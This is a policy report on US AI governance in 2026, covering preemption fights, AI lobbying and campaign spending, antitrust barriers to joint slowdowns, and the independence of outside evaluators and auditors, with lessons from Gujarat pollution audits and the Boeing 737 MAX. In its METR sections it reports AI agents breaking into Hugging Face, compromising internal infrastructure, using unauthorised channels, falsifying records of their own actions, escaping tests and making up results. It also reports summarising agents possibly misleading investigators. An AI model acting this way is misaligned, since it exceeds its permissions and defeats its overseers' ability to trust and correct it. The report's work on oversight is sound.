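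The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not in other areas. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed replacing this restriction with a federal minimum that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

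The industry's best argument for a single standard is that following many different ones is costly. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that inconsistent laws hurt small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states act because Congress does not, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both positions. CCIA also claims that a federal override of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

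### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta about $24 million, though Meta's total covers every subject it lobbies on. AI interests have since spent far more on political campaigns than OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying that year.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light national AI rules in place of state ones. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group says its network raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee told the Federal Election Commission it had raised $50.3 million, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in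 the Midterms* (2026). The network includes a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors.

On the opposing side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's $40 million was more than 50 times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

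| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's success rate overstates its influence, because it spent money on many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After the race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI employees protested.

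Leading the Future and Public First both had setbacks in November. Leading the Future and an allied committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First helped elect Wiener to Congress, but seven of its candidates lost.

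Money may matter more for blocking laws than for passing them. The Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block a bill. But many of those senators will notice the exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

### Developers who ask for a slower pace

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Congress never created one. The requests became more urgent in 2026, and employees of AI companies called for government action in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

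Three days later, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed evaluators embedded inside developers, coordination within the industry on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

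The developers got the Accord before the end of the month. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary, so the government adopted some of the safeguards but not the legal obligation that OpenAI had requested.

A company risks little by calling for regulation if it expects Congress to do nothing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and spent $40 million on candidates who favour oversight, which is some evidence that it is serious. OpenAI's record is mixed. It supported the amended RAISE Act, but it had opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not proof of company policy.

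### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competitors that agree to delay their next models are agreeing to sell less for a time. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement between rivals to limit output without considering whether it did any good. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

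Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers that claim a race is making AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

A shared safety test might survive an antitrust challenge, because courts often weigh the benefits of an industry standard against the harm to competition. An agreement not to launch before June is much riskier. Each developer may pause on its own, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961.

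The surest solution is for Congress either to order developers to slow down, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary, or to exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. An exemption would have to specify which decisions companies may make together, who supervises them and when it ends. Without such limits, the leading developers could use a safety agreement to divide the market or hold back smaller rivals.

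The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower route, letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and giving companies that follow the terms a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. The procedure is one of the few parts of the Act with no expiry date. The Justice Department can also tell companies by letter, in advance, that it does not plan to sue over a proposal, but customers can still sue.

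Any of these permissions would make developers more dependent on the state. A company that relied on an agreement and delayed a profitable model would suffer if officials withdrew their permission.

#### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described the subject as AI safety, so the inquiry is not evidence that the FTC suspects an illegal agreement. But the FTC enforces both competition and consumer protection law, and can compel companies to produce internal documents. If those documents include discussions between rivals about delaying models, a safety inquiry could lead to an antitrust case. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid such discussions until they have legal permission.

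The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. His agency is investigating companies whose relations with the government he helps coordinate. The attorney general would also have to consult him before approving a joint slowdown under the Defense Production Act.

### The companies' defence

Developers argue that lawmakers should listen to them because they know the technology best, and regulators do need that knowledge. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, though a critic of the EU process, told Corporate Europe Observatory that developers' direct access could be seen as a compromise, since the drafters also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require.

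But the argument does not cover everything developers asked for. Writers know at least as much as Google about what copyright infringement costs them, and rights groups know a great deal about discrimination. Technical knowledge also does not justify showing a company a final draft before members of parliament see it.

A hearing can give developers a similar advantage even if they ask for nothing improper. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the overwhelming majority of participants came from the technology industry, and that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American. She interpreted what people said and did not measure its effect on any law.

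Developers can also reply that they do not lobby as a single bloc. Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future spent millions against each other, and Musk supported a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. These disagreements help lawmakers, because one developer can tell them when another is exaggerating the cost of a rule. This helps least when the companies' interests coincide, as Google's and Microsoft's did on discrimination.

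## Can evaluators, researchers and auditors be independent of the developers they check?

Outside evaluators can be independent of a developer in some ways, but none is independent in every way. METR takes no money from AI companies and has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, yet it needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Commercial auditors have a further problem if the company they check also chooses and pays them. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors hired that way hid most violations, but auditors reported far more honestly when someone else assigned and paid them.

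### Access, money, publication and careers

An evaluator may depend on a developer for access, money, permission to publish and its staff's future jobs, and ending one of these dependencies does not end the others.

#### Access

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but only the developer can give an outsider access to an unreleased model, its internal monitors or its training records. METR had few rights to such access in its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as "informal" and admitting that it did not yet have formal arrangements with commitments on access.

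Developers have shown METR much more since then. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But the developers gave all this access voluntarily and could refuse it next time.

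If evaluators protect confidential information well, developers will find it harder to justify refusing them access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its staff may see. METR has also disclosed two of its own security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but a developer that wanted to keep evaluators out could cite either incident.

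#### Money

METR is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals. It refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, which would be an obvious way around the first rule. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. That is more than seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though donors may pay it over several years.

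METR accepts free use of developers' models, which can be worth a lot. It also gets money from governments. UK AISI is one of its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. These dependencies are small, but a critic of UK AISI's work might not want METR to judge that work.

Apollo Research, a London organisation known for testing whether models deceive their users, disagrees about payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger and older industries. It relies on policies about conflicts of interest, security and publishing to protect its work. There is a good argument for this, since donors can lose interest and there may never be enough of them to pay for checks on every important model. But a paying customer can go to another evaluator after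 an unwelcome report, and a conflict-of-interest policy does not replace the lost income.

#### Publication

Developers have a good reason to remove some details from a report, such as a security hole they haven't fixed or a training method that a rival could copy. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or the worst finding. To address this, METR puts a short statement at the top of a report about whether the redactions matter. In its study of four developers, for example, it stated that no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. The public still has to take METR's word for this, but METR has less reason than the developer to mislead them.

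#### Careers

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it competes with those companies for staff. The reason she gives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* is that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of training, which few people outside the companies understand.

Evaluators can later go to work for the developers they check, and hoping for such a job may make them lenient, as Laffont and Tirole warned. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure works well for conflicts such as shares or a spouse's job, but evaluators are unlikely to disclose that they hope to work for a developer.

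### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still going on. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR spent six days in OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to show what OpenAI controlled and what the investigators controlled.

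#### What the investigators saw

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. It had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way tends to confirm the developer's existing idea of what happened, because it leaves out agents that did something nobody thought to search for.

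The investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. For the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The selection rule was simple this time and covered agents that had used their main message board for coordinating. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

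METR also tested whether the new data was complete. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the data covered a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps. Any evaluator could use this kind of check, because it does not require trusting the developer's description of its records.

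The investigators could not use the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data, though they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

METR had too much material to read in six days, so it had AI agents read most of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR caught them making mistakes and describing bad behaviour too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had misled it deliberately. METR took no fee, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limit for the model tenfold. Even an evaluator that paid for its own computing would have needed OpenAI's consent to feed confidential transcripts into another company's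 model.

#### Who set the limits

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

The agreement left out a lot that the public would want to know. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and compromised parts of its own infrastructure after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. METR also had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the company's planned remedies were adequate.

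METR's standard for such investigations is higher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which developers' agents defied their users, escaped from a test or made up results, so it was reasonable to ask about the wider pattern.

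#### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said it had flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

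OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. More important, METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried other developers might stop inviting investigators if the report hurt OpenAI too much. METR wrote that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

If independence means disregarding what the other side would prefer, METR lost some of it here even where OpenAI asked for nothing. METR still published the damaging findings that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. It is hard to imagine OpenAI choosing to publish the footnote either. The investigation therefore gives good reason to trust what METR reported, but much weaker reason to trust that OpenAI's terms let METR look everywhere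 it needed to.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, so it doesn't have to wait to be invited in after something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators. Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence".

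Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

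Reuters also saw a contract of the kind developers already use with some evaluation firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts a firm depends on who decides what is confidential, because information about how a company built a model may also explain why the model is dangerous.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator might learn things worth billions to a competitor. But some of the remedies discussed would weaken the evaluation. One was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, which might stop other employees from speaking frankly. Another was to prevent someone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, but an evaluator who has seen only one company has trouble telling whether its practices are unusually careless.

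#### The terms that Anthropic announced

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic plans to sort its evaluators into three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

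| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

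METR's terms with Anthropic are better than those it had with OpenAI in the summer. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, whereas Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions and cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it may say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio's position is weaker. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period makes sense for Anthropic, which needs to find out whether it can trust an evaluator with secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to soften any criticism in its first review.

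Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a commercial firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture fails that test, and a harsh report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

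Anthropic's own principles appear to support the same conclusion. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian report on the October announcement, mentions shares in the developer and funding from it as examples of what evaluators should not have. METR has neither. Accenture could still do useful work, because a large firm can supply more staff than a non-profit and has experience of checking big organisations, but its favourable findings deserve less weight than METR's.

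### Universities and industry money

Academics could check developers without a contract, but many also depend on the industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, but found no case of a company buying a particular result.

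Researchers can depend on developers for more than salary funding. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A doctoral student who wants to study the most capable models therefore often needs a company's computers or data, and will probably apply for a job there a few years later.

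None of this proves that sponsors change what AI researchers find. The best evidence that sponsors can change findings comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI has no comparable body of trials. A company may well fund people who already agree with it, which would produce the same pattern even if the funding changed no one's views.

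Funding may have more effect on which questions researchers ask. A professor with free access to a company's model can publish many papers on how to make it more accurate, and might never apply for a grant to examine the company's incident records. Public computing resources for universities would reduce this dependence, though they would not give academics access to unreleased models.

### Testing without the developer's permission

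A researcher can avoid a developer's conditions for special access by testing the product on sale, but the terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. The researcher may also face a lawsuit under laws against hacking or copyright infringement.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. A promise not to sue isn't enough on its own, because a company can still end a project by suspending the account it depends on.

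Developers can object that a criminal looking for weapon instructions would also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer. Either would take the decision away from the company being examined. Some developers already run programmes that give researchers access, but the company chooses who takes part.

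American law gives testers partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far "security" covers tests for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who bypass AI models' safeguards to study the models' flaws. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not remove.

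A statute could require developers to keep both promises. This would be inexpensive and would bring in many testers that no developer had picked. But it would help only with products that outsiders can access, so nobody could have used it to investigate the Hugging Face incident, whose main model OpenAI never sold.

### What the Accord requires

Much of the industry promised external auditing in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord describes four layers of control. CNA listed the dates that officials and the companies set for them on 3 December.

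| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December |
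| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of both sets of auditors and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An audit normally compares what a company does with a written rule, and until January the auditor may have only a draft. This may help if auditors can comment on the standards before companies adopt them, but someone who helps to write a rule is a worse judge of whether it was strict enough.

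Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and designates no agency to supervise it. The Accord also names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

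The Accord does not define independence either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from the formal qualifications she wants. Her examples are still good, and nothing in the Accord prevents either.

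Auditors' reports go to the company's board committee, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish them. A board can replace a chief executive who ignores a warning, which METR cannot do. But directors owe duties to the company and may prefer to handle bad news quietly. If no one publishes the reports, the government and the public would learn only that an audit took place.

### Audit duties in Illinois and California

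Illinois SB 315 requires developers to submit their safety practices to outside audits. This solves the Accord's biggest problem, since a company cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But the auditor's independence still depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who sees the report.

California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors. A register makes it possible to bar auditors who sign dishonest reports, but on its own it doesn't give developers a reason to hire an auditor.

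State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, also from 2025, would have created a new kind of private overseer. In its early version, California's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but developers had an incentive to seek it because they could use it as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI.

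The three measures would work better together than alone. A duty like the one in Illinois creates demand for audits, and a register like California's gives the state some control over who does them. SB 813 is the riskiest of the three because a mistaken certificate would mislead the public and could also make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

### Should private overseers compete?

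SB 813 resembles a plan by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball set it out in his 2025 framework for private governance, where he also warned of developers' influence over a central regulator. Under his plan, government would authorise and supervise private bodies that certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

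One argument for this plan is speed. A legislature might take two years to change a testing rule, while a private body could change its own within weeks of learning about a new kind of attack. A private body could also pay engineers industry salaries, which CAISI cannot afford. If one body adopted a foolish rule, the others would not have to follow it, and developers and the public could compare the results.

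One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Suppose two bodies are equally competent, but one usually asks for three more weeks of testing. If each week of delay costs $50 million, a developer saves $150 million by choosing the more lenient body, far more than any likely difference in fees. Even if nobody is corrupt, the stricter body loses customers until it relaxes its rules or closes.

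Ball's safeguard is the government's power to withdraw a certifying body's licence. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its legal protection, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a body that looks too lenient. This should work to some extent, because the protection is worth most to companies that might face very large claims. But to withdraw a licence, officials would have to be willing to expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once. They would probably do so only after serious harm, by which time the lenient body might have been certifying models for years.

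The plan would be safer if developers could not choose their overseer. Overseers would then have to compete in another way. For example, the government could send more work to those whose past assessments proved most accurate. That would keep the advantages of private staff and varied methods while removing most of the reward for leniency.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

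The experiment covered 473 plants. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 got a new system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again.
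- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those second measurements.

The researchers also compared auditors' reports under the old system with independent measurements from the plants. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made up a convenient number or took no measurement at all.

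Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. During the experiment, some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The difference therefore came mainly from the terms of the work rather than from the new system attracting better auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The drop in emissions matters more than the honest reports, because audits are meant to change what companies do. The regulator could fine or close plants and tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violators, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate reading.

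The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, payment or checking alone. The effect is still strikingly large for a reform that did not require more honest people or tougher pollution limits. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its auditing system in 2015.

#### What AI auditing could copy

A common pool would be the easiest part to copy. If each of the Accord's six signatories paid in $10 million a year, the pool would receive $60 million a year, not far below what METR raised in its record half-year. Developers would pay for audits, as Apollo's argument for fair pay requires, but no auditor would lose income by displeasing one of them. If ministers or the White House could direct the agency running the pool, though, auditors would depend on the government instead of developers. A board whose members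 have fixed terms and come from several backgrounds would be safer.

Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had enough auditing firms to cover hundreds of plants. Perhaps a handful of organisations could examine a frontier developer's internal systems. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this shortage by letting a developer go without a qualified outside evaluator if it has searched properly and found none. But a random draw among just three competent teams would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest. The draw would have to exclude firms that do other business with the developer, which would rule out Accenture for Anthropic but not necessarily for Meta.

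Assignments would also need to last longer than they did for a factory. METR needed three visits to understand one incident, and a new team each year would spend much of its time learning how the company works. A non-renewable term of two or three years would give an auditor time to learn, and no reason to please the developer in the hope of being reappointed.

Second measurements could work better in AI than in Gujarat in one respect, because another team can check exactly the same saved transcript that the first one saw, while smoke from a chimney changes from hour to hour. Government testers such as UK AISI could repeat a random tenth of an auditor's tests. The developer would have to keep the model and its records available, and OpenAI's decision to shut down the main model in the Hugging Face incident shows how easily that can fail, even if it was the safe thing to do.

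Paying auditors for accuracy would suit only some of their work. If two teams measure how often a model's safeguards fail under the same attack, their figures should nearly match. But they may reasonably disagree about whether a model would behave differently if it knew that nobody was watching. On questions like that, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage auditors to give the conventional answer, even though a good auditor sometimes has to be the first to see a problem.

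Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to measure against and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it, neither of which the Accord supplies. Honest AI audits could still be useful without them, because customers, insurers and boards would read the results. But a developer that faces no penalty may find it cheaper to accept a bad report than to delay a model, particularly if only its board sees the report.

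## What happened in other industries that shared safety work with the state?

Companies in several industries older than AI have done safety work for the government or paid for it. This has worked best where a regulator knew enough to check the work and could shut a company down, as in American nuclear power. It went worst in aviation, where Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf and the regulator did not understand software that contributed to two crashes. Drug companies' fees made reviews faster, but there is dispute over how much this reduced safety, if at all. Defence research centres such as RAND have been more independent of industry than of the armed forces that pay them.

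### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every American airliner design. Its staff is limited, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. Under a programme created in 2005, a manufacturer such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees, whom it continues to pay, to check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA is supposed to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs, review new or safety-critical ones itself, and issue the final certificate.

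In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 tasks (87%). These figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

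#### What the regulator did not know

MCAS began as a fairly mild function for unusual high-speed turns, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some certification documents did not reflect the changes.

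Boeing had given MCAS a less critical safety rating, which spared it more complex assessments, and did not alert the FAA's certification engineers to the changes in the system. The FAA then let Boeing remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The official who approved this told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). But the FAA's own flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked over a wider range, so the agency already had some of the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people making the decision.

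Boeing's representatives knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about this told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later brought down both aircraft, but did not tell the FAA either.

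Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, and the representatives did not always break a rule by staying silent. They also had reasons to be careful at work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House committee blamed regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing in two disputes that were not about MCAS, one over a rudder cable on the MAX and the other over lightning protection on the 787. The FAA's experts did not object to MCAS because they did not know enough about it.

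Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA after the crashes, admitted that certification could be improved but denied that the system was broken, Good Morning America reported. The international reviewers partly supported him, noting that most aviation authorities delegate and that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. But the FAA had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft. This is a problem for any system of delegation, because a regulator has to understand a design before it can tell which parts are safe to delegate.

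In 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

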